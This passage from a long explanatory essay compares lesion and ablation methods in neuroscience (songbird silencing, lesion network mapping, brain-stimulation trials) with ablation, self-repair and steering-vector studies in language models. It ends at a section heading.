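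So HVC can produce the song without Nif, but not immediately after losing Nif's input. In a simulation, Otchy and colleagues modelled HVC as a chain of neurons that each set off the next. Without input from Nif, many neurons no longer reached the level at which they fire, and the chain slowed down or stopped early. When the simulated neurons gradually became easier to excite, the chain recovered. The real birds' songs also slowed down and broke off early before recovering, as the researchers had predicted from the simulation. Other mechanisms could still be responsible, and nobody knows which downstream circuits the silencing disturbed in the rats.

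The team proposes calling an area "instructive" if it contributes information or computation that a behaviour needs, and "permissive" if the behaviour only needs the area to be active. Nif seems to be permissive for adult song. The silencing experiment correctly showed that a bird can't sing properly when Nif is suddenly silenced, but it would be wrong to conclude that Nif stores part of the song. Someone who acted on that conclusion and destroyed Nif to stop a bird singing would get about a day of bad song before the old song returned.

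### Silencing one side or both

Temporary silencing can also make an area look less important than it is. Li, Daie and colleagues (2016), in *Robust neuronal dynamics in premotor cortex during motor planning*, studied an area where mice hold a planned movement in mind before making it. Both halves of the brain have this area. Neuroscience News' *Left or Right?* reported that an earlier study by the same group had found about equal numbers of cells for leftward and rightward movements in each half.

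When Li and colleagues silenced a large part of one side, the activity that prepares a particular movement soon returned, but it did not return after they silenced both sides. A researcher who had tested only one side at a time could have wrongly concluded that neither was needed. Ablating only A or only B in the three-unit network could lead to the same error.

After researchers cut the corpus callosum, the bundle of fibres that joins the two halves of the brain, each half could still maintain the planned movement independently. Each half therefore needs the other to recover from a disturbance, but not to work normally. Similar redundancy can also make an attempt to steer a language model at a single place fail.

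### Transistors for Donkey Kong

Nobody knows for certain what each part of a brain does, so it is hard to say how often lesion studies mislead researchers. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, therefore tried the methods of neuroscience on a chip that engineers understand completely, the MOS 6502. The Apple I used this processor, and an Atari games console used a nearly identical version. Other researchers had reconstructed all the chip's connections from microscope photographs, which made it possible to simulate each of its 3,510 transistors. Jonas and Kording treated three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's "behaviours".

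Jonas and Kording removed one transistor at a time and checked whether the processor could still start each of three games. Removing any of 1,565 transistors made no difference, removing any of 1,560 others stopped all three games, and removing any of the remaining 385 stopped one or two. Some of those 385 affected only a single game, which might tempt someone to conclude that a transistor is specific to Donkey Kong.

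No transistor is specific to one game. The transistors carry out simple operations, such as adding two binary digits, and a game fails if it needs the missing operation while starting up. If removing one transistor stops only Donkey Kong and removing another stops only Space Invaders, the two results together form a textbook double dissociation. Both results would be repeatable, but they would reveal little about what either transistor does or which other games would fail without it.

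The choice of behaviours is partly at fault. A game involves many operations at once, and three games are a tiny sample of what the chip can run. Jonas and Kording suggest that the lesions could have been more meaningful if the processor had repeated a single mathematical operation at every step. Neuroscientists can rarely isolate one operation in a brain like that. Researchers can more easily come close to this in a language model, for instance by using pairs of prompts that differ in one word.

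The chip should have been an easy case because it has one type of transistor, behaves the same way every time, and allows any experiment. Jonas and Kording warn against generalising from processors to brains, which differ in design and have far more connections per unit, but they see little reason to expect the methods to work better on brains. A different program might well have needed some of the 1,565 transistors whose removal had no effect.

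### Self-repair in language models

Ablating part of a language model often does less damage than the part's apparent role suggests. Kevin Wang and colleagues found this in GPT-2 Small when studying sentences in which John gives milk to Mary. When they ablated the attention heads that copy the right name to the output, other heads, which they called backup name movers, did more of the copying. Heads that normally make the right name less likely also did so less strongly. These changes, known as self-repair, partly preserved the behaviour.

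*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) reviews more examples of self-repair, which several teams found between 2023 and 2024. McGrath and colleagues saw whole layers compensate for one another in Chinchilla 7B, a Google DeepMind model, and called this the Hydra effect. McDougall and colleagues explained one case in GPT-2 Small. One attention head suppresses whatever token the model is about to predict, so if an ablation removes the prediction, the head has less to suppress. Rushing and Nanda attributed part of self-repair to LayerNorm, the step that rescales the residual stream, and part to a few neurons that counteract an earlier head and do so less when it is removed. They concluded that self-repair is noisy and unlikely to have a single explanation.

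The songbird brain region HVC recovered because its neurons changed over hours and days, whereas a language model's weights don't change while it runs. The word "repair" is therefore misleading if it suggests that the model reacts to damage as a brain does. After an ablation, the other components respond to the altered input as their existing weights determine. Researchers could still ask whether the compensating components are idle until something goes wrong or do the same thing all along.

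### Ablation as a dose

Ahmad and colleagues argue for the second possibility. They gave four models, each with about 7 to 9 billion parameters, true and false versions of the same statement and asked whether each version was true. They measured the verdict by the margin, the average score of words for the right answer minus the average score of words for the wrong one. In each model, one or two neurons, which they call the core, accounted for 53% to 57% of the total effect.

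Instead of deleting the core, they varied its signal by degrees. Let *a* be the core neuron's activity on one statement and *a′* its activity on the statement's partner. If they set the neuron to a value *v*, the dose is

λ = 2(m − v) / (a′ − a), where m = (a + a′)/2

A dose of +1 leaves the neuron as it was. A dose of 0 puts it halfway between the two statements, where it carries no information about which is true, and a dose of −1 gives it the partner's value. At each dose they measured how much some later unit contributed to the margin, by replacing that unit's activity with its activity on the partner statement and seeing how much of the margin disappeared. For doses between −1 and +1, they found approximately this law:

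E(λ) = own + γλ

E is the later unit's contribution, which is negative if the unit works against the right answer. "Own" is its contribution when the core carries no signal. The slope γ is how much that contribution changes as the core's signal increases. A unit with a negative γ is called a counterweight because it opposes the core, and one with a positive γ is called a relay.

As an invented example of how this produces apparent repair, suppose the core neuron's activity is 3 on a true statement and −1 on its false partner, and a later unit has own = 1 and γ = −2.

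| Core neuron set to | Dose λ | Unit's contribution, 1 − 2λ |
|---|---|---|
| 3, its normal value | +1 | −1 |
| 1, the midpoint | 0 | +1 |
| 0, a zero ablation | −0.5 | +2 |
| −1, the partner's value | −1 | +3 |

With the core intact, the unit lowers the margin by 1. After a zero ablation of the core, it raises the margin by 2. The unit follows the same linear function in both cases, so it hasn't changed, even though it looks like a backup that has switched on.

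The table also shows that zero ablation is not neutral, because it took the core past the midpoint and part of the way towards the opposite answer. On the false statement, where the neuron's normal value is −1, the same ablation is a dose of +0.5 and removes only part of the signal. If the unit has the same "own" there, its contribution rises by 1 instead of 3, so ablating the same neuron would seem to cause three times as much repair for the true statement as for the false one.

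Setting the neuron to its average over a dataset has a related problem. If that average is 1.2, the dose for the true statement above is +0.1, which is close to neutral. But if the neuron's values on another pair of statements are 1.1 and 0.9, the dose for the statement with the value 1.1 is +2, so the ablation doubles the signal it was meant to remove. Copying in a value from another input gives a dose that depends on that input.

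### How well the law holds

Ahmad and colleagues chose the later units from the weights alone, picking those that directly promote or suppress words about truth and falsity. Of the 81 units that the core could influence, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero: 52 counterweights and 16 relays. They fitted the lines to doses of +1, 0 and −1, then tested doses of +0.5 and −0.5. The typical error was 9% of a unit's range of response. Beyond −1 the response levelled off, so the law covers only doses within the range of the neuron's two natural values. Over the full set of doses, one neuron in Gemma-2-9B went from lowering the combined margin for the two statements by 2.1 to raising it by 3.9.

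This is good evidence that the counterweights were already active before any ablation. It is weaker evidence for the exact shape of the response, since a gentle curve could also pass close to the results at those five doses. The 68 units are those that respond to the core at all, so that figure doesn't show whether each response is a straight line. The team also picked the units for their link with truth words, so the ratio of counterweights to relays may not hold elsewhere.

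Two further results support the idea that the coupling is a fixed property of the model. A later unit's slope tended to be larger when what the unit reads from the residual stream more closely matched what the core writes to it, with rank correlations from 0.55 to 0.82 across the four models. However, this match does not predict the slope's sign, and it is about as closely related to the unit's effect in the intact model as it is to the slope. In GPT-2 Small, seven of the ten heads the team could test on the name task followed the law, and all seven were counterweights.

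The remaining three heads in GPT-2 Small and 13 units in the larger models did not clearly fit. LayerNorm explained at most 4.5% of the compensation the team checked, but it may matter more in other tasks, since they studied one kind of question at a single token. The models with two core neurons also showed some ordinary redundancy. At low doses, disturbing both neurons moved the later units more than the sum of disturbing each one alone, apparently because when only one is disturbed, the other still carries part of the signal.

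### What an ablation measures

If the account is right, the drop in performance after an ablation reflects both the loss of the part's own contribution and the resulting changes in everything downstream. Suppose the core neuron in the example directly adds 4 to the margin, and that contributions add up. Moving the neuron to the midpoint removes those 4, but the counterweight then goes from −1 to +1, which adds 2, so the margin falls by only 2.

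The figure of 2 is the right one for a researcher who wants to weaken the behaviour by holding the neuron at its midpoint, because the counterweight will still be there when the change is made. A researcher describing the mechanism would underestimate the neuron's effect by half if they used it. The case for intervening therefore rests on the net effect of the actual change, at the strength the developer intends to use. A zero ablation in the laboratory is a poor guide to a partial reduction in a deployed model, and vice versa.

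Counterweights also make it risky to judge a part by its effect in the intact model. The unit in the example lowers the margin, so a developer might delete it to make the model's answers more reliable. But if another edit later weakened the core, the deleted unit would have supported the right answer.

### Controls for ablations

An ablation can support a claim about a component only if it removes that component. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, found that some existing research code removed the wrong thing. Each attention layer of GPT-2 Small has 12 heads. The layer places their outputs side by side in one vector, then multiplies it by a matrix that mixes them. Removing a head requires zeroing its section before the mixing. The code zeroed a section of the same size afterwards, when every number already combined contributions from all 12 heads.

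The model had to supply the missing word in a repeated list, such as "river stone cloud lamp. river stone cloud". Across all 144 heads, the effects measured by the faulty method had almost no correlation with the correct ones (0.057). The two methods also shared none of the five heads that seemed most important under each. The faulty code ran without errors and produced a normal-looking ranking, so only checking what it had zeroed could reveal the problem.

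Using the correct method, Huang picked the five most important heads on half of the examples and tested them on the other half. Ablating one of them lowered the log-probability of the right word by 0.412 on average, which multiplies its probability by about 0.66. For comparison, Huang drew 1,000 random sets of five heads, and another 1,000 sets with the same number of heads from each layer as the chosen five. The average drops were 0.029 and 0.051. No set of either kind matched the chosen heads, so those heads clearly matter for copying.

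Measuring accuracy could easily have produced a false single dissociation, making the ablated components seem to matter *specifically* for copying. The control task was simple addition, at which GPT-2 Small scored 0%. Accuracy can't fall below zero, so no ablation could have seemed to harm addition, and any loss of accuracy in copying would have looked specific. Accuracy could also have hidden damage to copying, where it started at 99.5%, because the model can become much less confident in the right word while still ranking it first. Log-probability avoids both problems because it can keep falling.

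By that measure, ablating the five heads affected copying by only 0.139 more than addition, so it did about two thirds as much harm to addition as to copying. Random sets of heads produced a difference at least as large 7.8% of the time. In a larger repeat that Huang had committed to in advance, the difference shrank to 0.056, and random sets matched or exceeded it 27.4% of the time. Four of the five heads are in the model's first two layers, and they may supply something that many tasks need. DistilGPT2, a smaller model in the same family, did show a specific effect, so the result varies even within one model family.

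Huang did not repeat the test with average values or values from other inputs instead of zero. Some of the measured harm may therefore come from giving later layers an input they never received in training. The controls reduce this concern about the claim that these heads matter more than others, since Huang zeroed all the heads in the same way, but they don't remove it.

### Where brains and networks differ

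Huang's tests confirmed that removing the ablation restored the model's original output exactly. When Huang reran the experiments from the beginning, the result files were identical except for the time of day. Neuroscientists can't reverse or repeat an experiment this exactly. Otchy and colleagues had to check where their drug had spread, discard seven of 11 birds from the main analysis because too much of Nif had survived, and record from only one region at a time. In a language model, researchers can save every activation before and after an ablation and see which later components changed.

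Ablating parts of a model also avoids some assumptions that Teuber's method needed. Patients' lesions can't be undone, so a double dissociation usually compares two people and assumes that their brains were organised alike. In a model, researchers can remove one part, restore it, and then remove the other. They can also ablate pairs and larger groups, vary the strength of the ablation, and repeat the procedure at thousands of random places to see what chance would produce.

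The effects of removing a part are harder to judge in a network than in a finch. Otchy and colleagues could tell the shock of losing Nif from the loss of something essential because finches recover from the shock, but a model with fixed weights does not recover, however long it runs. If a component contributes no information but later layers need its usual level of activity, zeroing it will permanently damage the behaviour and make the component look as important as one that computes the answer. Replacing its output with its average is a rough substitute for the finch's recovery, because the later layers keep their usual input and lose only what varied between prompts. Another is to train the ablated model a little further, although it may then learn a new way of doing the task instead of recovering the old one.

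## From brain maps to treatment targets

Doctors who treat the brain need a region to target, and a scan can suggest one. Suppose a region is unusually active in people with depression. This activity may cause the depression, compensate for it, or merely occur alongside it. Reducing the activity could help the patient in the first case, make them worse in the second and have no noticeable effect in the third. Neuroscientists call this missing step between a correlation and a treatment the causality gap.

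Other branches of medicine have the same problem. People with tuberculosis often run a fever, but fever medicine won't cure tuberculosis, because the infection causes the fever. Countries with a lot of tuberculosis also tend to have a lot of malaria, but malaria drugs won't cure tuberculosis either, because the two diseases are just common in the same poor countries.

In a typical brain-scanning experiment, researchers change what a person is doing and record how the brain responds, whereas a treatment has to change the brain to change what the person does or feels. Scanning became the main way of mapping the human brain in the late twentieth century, as studies of lesions and stimulation declined, but it has led to few new treatments.

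### Lesions, electrodes and magnetic pulses

Deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease came from the older kind of evidence. Surgeons had found that destroying a small part of the thalamus or the globus pallidus, deep in the brain, could relieve tremor and other movement problems. Those operations helped identify where surgeons now implant electrodes. In 1991, one team reported that continuous stimulation of part of the thalamus suppressed tremor over the long term.

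A lesion that relieves a symptom is strong evidence for a treatment target, because changing that place has already helped a patient. Doctors can also adjust an electrode or switch it off, which they can't do with a lesion. A lesion that *causes* a symptom is weaker evidence, because doctors have to guess that stimulating the same place will do the opposite. That guess has sometimes been right. Research on strokes helped to identify an area at the front of the brain as a target for treating depression with transcranial magnetic stimulation (TMS), which sends magnetic pulses through the scalp, and larger trials later confirmed that the treatment works.

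Even when the location is right, the direction of the change is hard to predict. In Parkinson's disease, destroying tissue and stimulating it can both help, although they seem like opposites. Rapid magnetic pulses are supposed to make the cortex more excitable, but in up to 30% of people they have no such effect or make it less excitable.

### How lesion network mapping works

Many symptoms have no obvious target because the lesions that cause them are scattered all over the brain. Lesion network mapping, which Aaron Boes, Michael Fox and others introduced in 2015, looks for a network that the scattered lesions have in common. Joutsa, Corp and Fox (2022), in *Lesion network mapping for symptom localization*, illustrate it with a study of 89 lesions that caused hallucinations:

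1. Researchers copy each lesion onto a standard template of the brain.
2. They work out which regions each location is normally connected to. For this they use scans of 1,000 healthy volunteers at rest, and correlate activity at the lesion's location with activity everywhere else. The patient's own scan is no use here, because the tissue at that location is gone.
3. They keep the strongest correlations for each lesion, lay the maps on top of one another, and look for regions that are connected to most of the lesions.
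4. They compare the result with maps of lesions that cause other symptoms, and keep the regions whose connections are both common among the hallucination lesions and specific to them.

All the lesions were connected to an area in the temporal lobe and to parts of the cerebellum. Lesions that caused visual hallucinations were also connected to a visual relay in the thalamus.

A region like this may not have been damaged in any patient, so the patients' injuries don't establish it as the place to stimulate. The injuries are direct evidence only about the places that were injured. Somebody would have to stimulate or damage the region they are all connected to in order to find out whether it affects the symptom. Joutsa and colleagues also point out that a lesion can lower activity in a connected region by removing excitatory input, or raise it by removing inhibitory input. How to infer the direction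 of the change from the correlations is still an open question.

Some evidence did link the maps to treatment. Lesions that cause parkinsonism are connected to a region called the claustrum, and the connections between patients' electrodes and that region correlated with how much the patients improved. However, Joutsa and colleagues acknowledged that all such evidence was retrospective, and called for trials that would choose targets from the maps in advance. (Fox owns patents on using brain connectivity to guide stimulation.)

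### The same map for different conditions

In December 2024, the neuroscientist Martijn van den Heuvel tried the method on psychosis and noticed that the published map looked a lot like those for addiction and depression. The Transmitter's *Methodological flaw may upend network mapping tool*, which covered the resulting paper in January 2026, reports that more than 200 studies and at least seven clinical trials rely on such maps. Based on its own survey, the paper makes the slightly weaker claim that 201 studies used or discussed the method.

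The paper, by van den Heuvel, Libedinsky and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the methodological foundation of lesion network mapping*, reduces steps 1 to 3 to simple arithmetic. Divide the brain into 1,000 regions and put the average connection between every pair of regions into a table, C. Each row of C lists one region's connections to all the others. Leaving aside the optional thresholds,

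map = sum over patients of (average of the rows of C that the patient's lesion covers)

The patients determine only which rows of C are summed. C comes from healthy volunteers and is the same for every disease. On a standard set of 50 lesions, the shortcut takes under 10 seconds and the full procedure takes 10 to 12 hours, but their maps are almost identical (average correlation 0.96).

An invented example shows why this is a problem. A brain has six ordinary regions, A to F, and one hub. Each ordinary region has a correlation of 1 with itself, 0.5 with the hub and 0.2 with each of the other five. Lesions in A, B and C cause one disease, and lesions in D, E and F cause another.

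| Lesions in | Hub | A, B and C (each) | D, E and F (each) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 1.5 | 1.4 | 0.6 |
| D, E, F | 1.5 | 0.6 | 1.4 |
| All six | 3.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

The hub scores highest for both diseases, though no patient had a lesion there. A doctor who stimulated the highest-scoring point on the map would treat both diseases in the same place. As lesions become more scattered, the map gets closer to the sum of all the rows of C, which describes how well connected each region is in healthy people.

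Real maps behave much like this. With 20 to 25 scattered lesions, a typical number for these studies, a map's correlation with the row sums of C is already above 0.62. Van den Heuvel and colleagues took the lesions from a study of patients whose sense of controlling their own actions was disturbed, and replaced them with lesions at random locations. Over 1,000 repetitions, the random maps had a median correlation of 0.84 with the original map. They also found that nine general properties of C explained 93% of the variation in maps for which they had the lesion data.

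VU Amsterdam's *Fundamental concerns about widely used method for mapping brain disorders* (2026) describes published maps as "almost identical", which fits many pairs of maps but not the average pair. Across 102 maps, the average correlation was 0.40, ignoring sign, and each map had a correlation above 0.6 with about 24 of the others. The more serious finding is that, of 78 maps compared with maps from random lesions, 70 failed to reach even a lenient threshold for being different.

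They conclude that several proposed targets, including one for substance use disorder, mostly reflect the average signal in the healthy volunteers. They want researchers to reassess these targets before using them in place of stimulation sites that are known to work. Sophia Frangou, a psychiatrist who was not involved, told The Transmitter that such targets will sometimes be correct "by accident".

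### The defence of the method

Boes replied that the developers already knew the maps drift towards the healthy average. Their remedy is to use a well-matched comparison group, whose map will have the same general pattern but differ in whatever matters for the symptom. In the invented example, subtracting the second disease's map from the first reduces the hub to 0 and leaves the real difference between the diseases, which is +0.8 for A, B and C and −0.8 for D, E and F. Boes also recommends testing whether a map predicts symptoms in new patients, and says that in his lab's work the maps often improve predictions.

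Shan Siddiqi, a Harvard psychiatrist who has co-authored more than 30 papers using the method, reanalysed his data with Fox and posted the results in February. Askham (2026) reports in *‘Overdue’ debate unfurls over neuroimaging method* that they concluded the maps do differ between diseases and the critique rests on wrong assumptions about how researchers apply the method. Siddiqi's main complaint is that the critics left out specificity testing (step 4).

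The critique does discuss specificity tests, though, and argues that they add little. The usual control group mixes lesions from many other disorders, which together are close to a random scatter. Its map is therefore close to the row sums of C, and the test shows only that the patients' lesions are not scattered evenly over the brain. In simulations with about 500,000 artificial lesions, 64% of the sets whose lesions overlapped only slightly passed both of the usual tests. This objection is weaker against the matched groups that Boes recommends. Van den Heuvel told Askham that no further testing can solve the basic problem that every map comes from the same table.

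Others take positions in between. František Váša, who works on machine learning and neuroscience at King's College London, thinks the critics found a real limitation but did not show that the maps contain *no* information about particular diseases. He also mentions a 2020 study in which the method failed to predict people's problems after a stroke. Janine Bijsterbosch, who reviewed the critique for the journal, found with her colleagues that maps based on symptoms also converge for unrelated conditions. She suggests that the shared pattern may be interesting in itself. Fox concedes that he and his colleagues never published clear instructions for the tests, so readers could easily miss how important the tests are.

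In May, Cui, Zhu and colleagues (2026) offered a possible way to settle some of this. In *Robust lesion network mapping reveals genuine symptom-specific networks*, they moved each set of lesions to random places 10,000 times, keeping their sizes, shapes and degree of overlap, and checked which regions were connected to more of the real lesions than chance would explain. The logic is the same as comparing a trained network with networks that have random weights. A hub is connected to many lesions wherever they are, so it now needs connections to more of the real lesions than other regions do to pass the test.

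Maps for visual deficits, amnesia and stuttering passed, but the migraine map and maps made from mixed or artificial lesions did not. So the method can find something for at least some conditions, and some published maps should probably be discarded. The visual map is the least surprising of the three that passed, since it highlights the visual cortex, where damage was already known to affect sight. Several members of the team declare roles or financial interests in companies, including one that sells motion-monitoring software.

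Cui and colleagues also compared two closely related conditions, in which patients are unaware of their own paralysis or their own blindness. After they removed what the two maps had in common, the rest of the paralysis map lay mainly in the motor network and the rest of the blindness map mainly in the visual network. This comparison is far more demanding than one with a mixture of unrelated lesions.

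Researchers have started to adopt such tests. *Heterogeneous Negative Gray Matter Volume Deviations Converge on a Shared Depression Circuit*, published in November, compares its map with maps from randomly placed areas of tissue loss and does not count the similarity of whole maps as evidence for a depression circuit.

Even a map that passes all these tests does not tell a doctor how to treat a patient. Tsukazaki, Takahashi and colleagues (2026) explain in *From Lesion Network Mapping in Humans to Causal Circuit Validation in Animals* that the method relies on correlations, so it cannot determine which part of a network produces the symptom, or whether to activate or inhibit that part. They propose answering both questions in animals, where researchers can switch particular cells and connections on or off, before trying the target in patients. Fox would judge the method by whether it helps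 patients, which the critique did not test. The Transmitter reports that attempts to relieve symptoms by stimulating the mapped networks have had mixed results so far.

### Two targets in one trial

In a 2026 *Nature* study of Parkinson's disease, Ren, Zhang and colleagues used brain mapping to identify a treatment target and then tested it in a trial. They studied the somato-cognitive action network (SCAN), which is thought to link action planning with whole-body control. SCAN is distinct from the neighbouring motor regions that each control one part of the body, such as a hand or a foot. The figures below come from Practical Neurology's *Large Multicohort Study Repositions Parkinson Disease as a Potential Network Disorder* (2026).

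The map came from the patients' own scans. In 166 people with Parkinson's disease, SCAN was more strongly connected to structures deep in the brain than in 60 healthy people. The team did not find this stronger connection in essential tremor, dystonia or ALS, three other disorders that affect movement. The usual targets of deep brain stimulation were also connected to SCAN rather than to the regions that control single body parts.

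On its own, this finding would not show that the excess connectivity causes patients' symptoms. The connectivity's correlation with the severity of their movement problems was only 0.162, so it accounted for less than 3% of the variation in severity. When 21 patients took levodopa, the standard drug, the connectivity fell and their movement improved, but that would happen whether the connectivity caused the symptoms or resulted from them.

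The team then randomly assigned 36 patients to receive magnetic stimulation of either SCAN or the regions for single body parts. They measured movement problems on a standard scale, where higher scores are worse. Scores fell by 13.48 points in the SCAN group and by 6.49 in the other (p = 0.0003).

Both groups received magnetic stimulation, so the difference of about 7 points is evidence about the choice of target. A trial comparing real stimulation with a sham version would test whether the treatment has any effect, which it could have even if the map used to choose the target was wrong. Comparing two targets does not show how much of the 6.49-point improvement would have happened with sham stimulation, since patients often improve when they expect to.

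The trial had only 36 patients, and a larger one could well find a smaller difference. SCAN did better than one plausible alternative, but that doesn't show it is the best target. Stimulating SCAN also reduced the excess connectivity, which fits the proposed mechanism. As with levodopa, though, the connectivity could have fallen because the patients were moving better.

Joutsa and colleagues suggest testing maps in trials with patients who already have electrodes. An implanted electrode has several contacts, and doctors can choose which to use. If a map is right, patients should improve most when the active contact is the one whose connections best match the map. Doctors could test many locations this way without another operation, and if the map failed, the patient would have undergone little more than a change of settings.

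Either kind of trial can justify a treatment even if the theory behind the target turns out to be wrong. A failed trial is harder to interpret, because the target could be wrong, or the stimulation could have been too weak or pushed activity in the wrong direction. A good map is therefore a reason to run a trial, but doctors need the trial's result before offering the treatment as routine care.

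## When a located direction can steer a model, and what else it changes

A doctor who stimulates the brain has to choose a target and a strength, and so does a researcher who steers a language model. The researcher picks a layer, a direction v and a strength α, and changes the residual stream h to

h′ = h + αv

A negative α pushes the model away from what v represents. The direction v is often a difference in means, such as the model's average activation on prompts about Paris minus its average on prompts about Seattle.

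Suppose that a model is about to write a plus or a minus sign, and that its residual stream holds only two numbers, the score for minus and the score for plus. If h = (3, 1), minus leads by 2 and plus has a probability of 12%. The direction for minus is v = (0.71, −0.71). Subtracting it with a strength of 2 gives

h′ = (3, 1) − 2 × (0.71, −0.71) = (1.58, 2.42)

Plus now leads by 0.84 and has a probability of 70%. If minus had led by 18 at the start, the same push would have left it ahead by about 15, and the model would still write minus even though the direction was just as correct.

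### Sign errors in five models

Language models sometimes write one wrong sign in a long calculation and then carry out every later step correctly. Qwen-2.5-72B, for example, gave the determinant of a matrix as 323 instead of 83 because it wrote a minus where it needed a plus. *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* tested steering on errors of this kind.

The researchers collected 1,528 faulty and 1,725 correct solutions from five models with 14 to 72 billion parameters. The tasks were determinants of 4×4 matrices and integration by parts, which both require a sign at predictable points. To locate the choice of sign within a model, they reran the model on its own solution up to the sign. They then used the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to the residual stream at each layer, to see which sign the model would write if it stopped at that layer. They took the layer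 where the written sign had its largest lead as the location of that choice.

In each of the ten model-task combinations, that layer was in the last quarter of the network for 70% to 100% of errors. Correct signs mostly peaked late too, so the method located where models write signs rather than the source of their errors.

The researchers then subtracted the direction for minus at a few late layers of each model, using three strengths. The table shows how many minus signs in faulty solutions flipped to plus as a result at the greatest strength.

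| Model | Determinant errors decided in the last quarter | Flipped, determinants | Flipped, integration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 72% | 39% | 54% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 80% | 28% | 37% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 94% | 35% | 81% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 95% | 34% | 76% |
| Phi-4-14B | 97% | 3% | 4% |

Phi-4 had the sharpest localisation but barely responded to steering. On held-out problems alone, the share of cases that flipped ranged from about 4% for Phi-4 on both tasks to 93% for Llama on integration. The 93% is 13 cases out of 14, so the 81% in the table, from 26 cases, is probably a better estimate.

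The successes depended on the direction and the layer. A random direction of the same size flipped 1 of 923 signs, and interventions at control layers had no effect. The team chose the layers and directions using a first batch of 1,000 solutions, then tested six preregistered predictions per model on the other 2,253. Of the 29 predictions it could score, 23 passed. One was that the best-localised model would steer least, so the team had predicted Phi-4's failure in advance.

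The study gives two good reasons for that failure. First, Phi-4's median lead for the written sign was 17.8, which makes that sign about 54 million times as likely as the other. Second, the model spreads the writing of the sign over some 15 late layers. When the researchers replaced the outputs of the 15 layers that contributed most with their averages, the lead fell by only 1.34, so other parts must also have contributed to it. Steering flipped only about half of the cases, even when its strength was tuned to each one. In Llama, by contrast, removing five layers together cut the lead by 4.25 on determinants and 7.09 on integration, more than removing any of 40 random sets of five did.

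A third explanation is less convincing. The paper distinguishes layers that always push towards minus from layers that amplify whichever sign the model already favours, and concludes that amplifiers resist steering. But Llama, its purest example of an amplifier, had the highest flip rate.

The study can't show how closely location and steerability are related in general, because every combination scored between 70% and 100% on localisation. "The last quarter of the network" is also a fairly coarse location. But one model that writes the sign in the expected place and doesn't respond to the intervention is enough to show that location doesn't guarantee steerability.

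### What predicts success better than location

*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) uses the logit lens to forecast whether steering will work. Billa measured how often a layer's residual stream, put straight through the output step, already gives the right answer to a prompt. He did this for 24 concepts with two possible answers each, in five models, and compared the highest share of right answers at any layer with the most that steering could raise the probability of a chosen answer. The rank correlation was between 0.86 and 0.91. For continents, the share peaked at about 0.7, and steering raised the probability of the chosen answer by 77 percentage points in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The share stayed below 0.05 for whether a number is odd or even, and steering typically added less than one point.

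This is because the output step is roughly additive, so the scores for h + v are close to the scores for h plus the scores for v. If v alone doesn't give the right word a relatively high score, adding v to h won't help much.

This explains why steering often fails at the middle layer, where many researchers steer by default. In Gemma-2-2B, a small nonlinear network could recover the right answer from a layer near the middle for more than 70% of prompts on each of five broader topics. The logit lens recovered none of the answers, and steering at middle layers had no effect. The layer held the information in a form that the output step could not use.

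Billa's forecast was tested only on single-token answers, where a measure based on the output step has an obvious advantage at predicting changes in a token's probability. Across topics that differed in format and number of answers, the correlation was only 0.18, which could easily be chance. Phi-4 is also evidence against alignment with the output as a complete explanation, because the sign study used the same logit lens and Phi-4's signs were very clear in its late layers.

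Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, supply what is missing. They measure how strongly a model expresses a concept by the total probability, P, of the words that express it. For a small step along a direction,

change in P ≈ capacity × responsiveness × alignment

Capacity is how much a step in that direction changes the scores of the model's possible next words, regardless of which words they are. Alignment is a correlation, from −1 to 1, between the words whose scores rise and the words that express the concept. Responsiveness is √(P(1 − P)). It is 0.5 when P is 50%, 0.1 when P is 1%, and 0.001 when P is one in a million, so a concept with a very low probability is very hard to promote. If we consider only the two signs, a lead of 17.8 gives a responsiveness of about 0.00014, which would explain why a well-aligned direction had so little effect in Phi-4.

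The test used four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, 50 concepts and 16,000 passages of web text. Compared with cases where all three factors were high, low capacity reduced the effect of steering by 84%, and low responsiveness reduced it by 95%. With low alignment, steering towards a concept could make the model express it less. Some of this follows from the formula, since a product is small when one of its factors is small. But the formula is exact only for tiny steps, so it was worth checking that the pattern holds for real interventions.

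Capacity and alignment can be high at different positions in the same prompt. One prompt stated that box A is blue and box B is green, then asked for the colour of box A. For steering towards "green", the last position had over three times the capacity of earlier positions, but an alignment of only 0.14. At the word "green", seven positions earlier, alignment was 0.88 and the predicted effect was 3.2 times as large as at the last position.

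The best direction for a concept also changes with the text. Shafran and Geva calculated it separately for different passages, and in most models the results were quite different (cosine similarity below 0.2). A direction calculated on one passage kept at most 40% of its alignment when used on another. A single "direction for trust" is therefore an average over passages and may fit a particular passage badly.

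Capacity was concentrated in the equivalent of 23 to 47 directions, about 1% of the residual stream's dimensions. Ordinary probes pick up many directions that predict a concept but have little effect on the output. When Shafran and Geva confined probes to the high-capacity directions, the median steering score rose by 17% in Llama to 118% in Gemma, while accuracy at detecting the concept fell only from 93.8% to 90.4%. However, the improved probes often did no better than a plain difference in means.

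For features from a sparse autoencoder, the dictionary is a weaker guide to how much steering strength a feature needs. Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) found in *Look Before You Steer* that features with many close neighbours in the dictionary tended to need less strength, with rank correlations as strong as −0.546.

### Pushing an answer or changing a state

A vector may steer a model well without changing what the model computes from. As the section on edits described, Shih and colleagues found that effective steering vectors were many times larger than the model's natural changes in activity. They also tested whether the model converts the added vector into a lasting state of its own, by adding the vector at its usual layer and subtracting it at a later one. If the model had already converted it by then, the subtraction would have no effect.

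Subtracting the vector soon after it was added removed the task-specific effect. Much of the effect survived only when the subtraction came in late layers, where unrelated directions of the same size had also begun to influence the answer. Another test changed which label stood for which answer. The unsteered models followed the new labels, but part of the steering effect still followed the old ones. The vector was apparently promoting a particular word rather than the idea of the correct answer.

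Their edit to a hidden bit in a written sequence of states had a different effect. Under one of the two sets of rules, when the model wrote the sequence itself, it followed the altered state about 86% of the time at each of the next three steps. Either kind of intervention may be enough to get a different word, but getting the model to reason from the change requires the second kind. Similarly, a fact edit is of limited use if the model can repeat the new fact but not draw conclusions from it.

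### Comparison with prompts and fine-tuning

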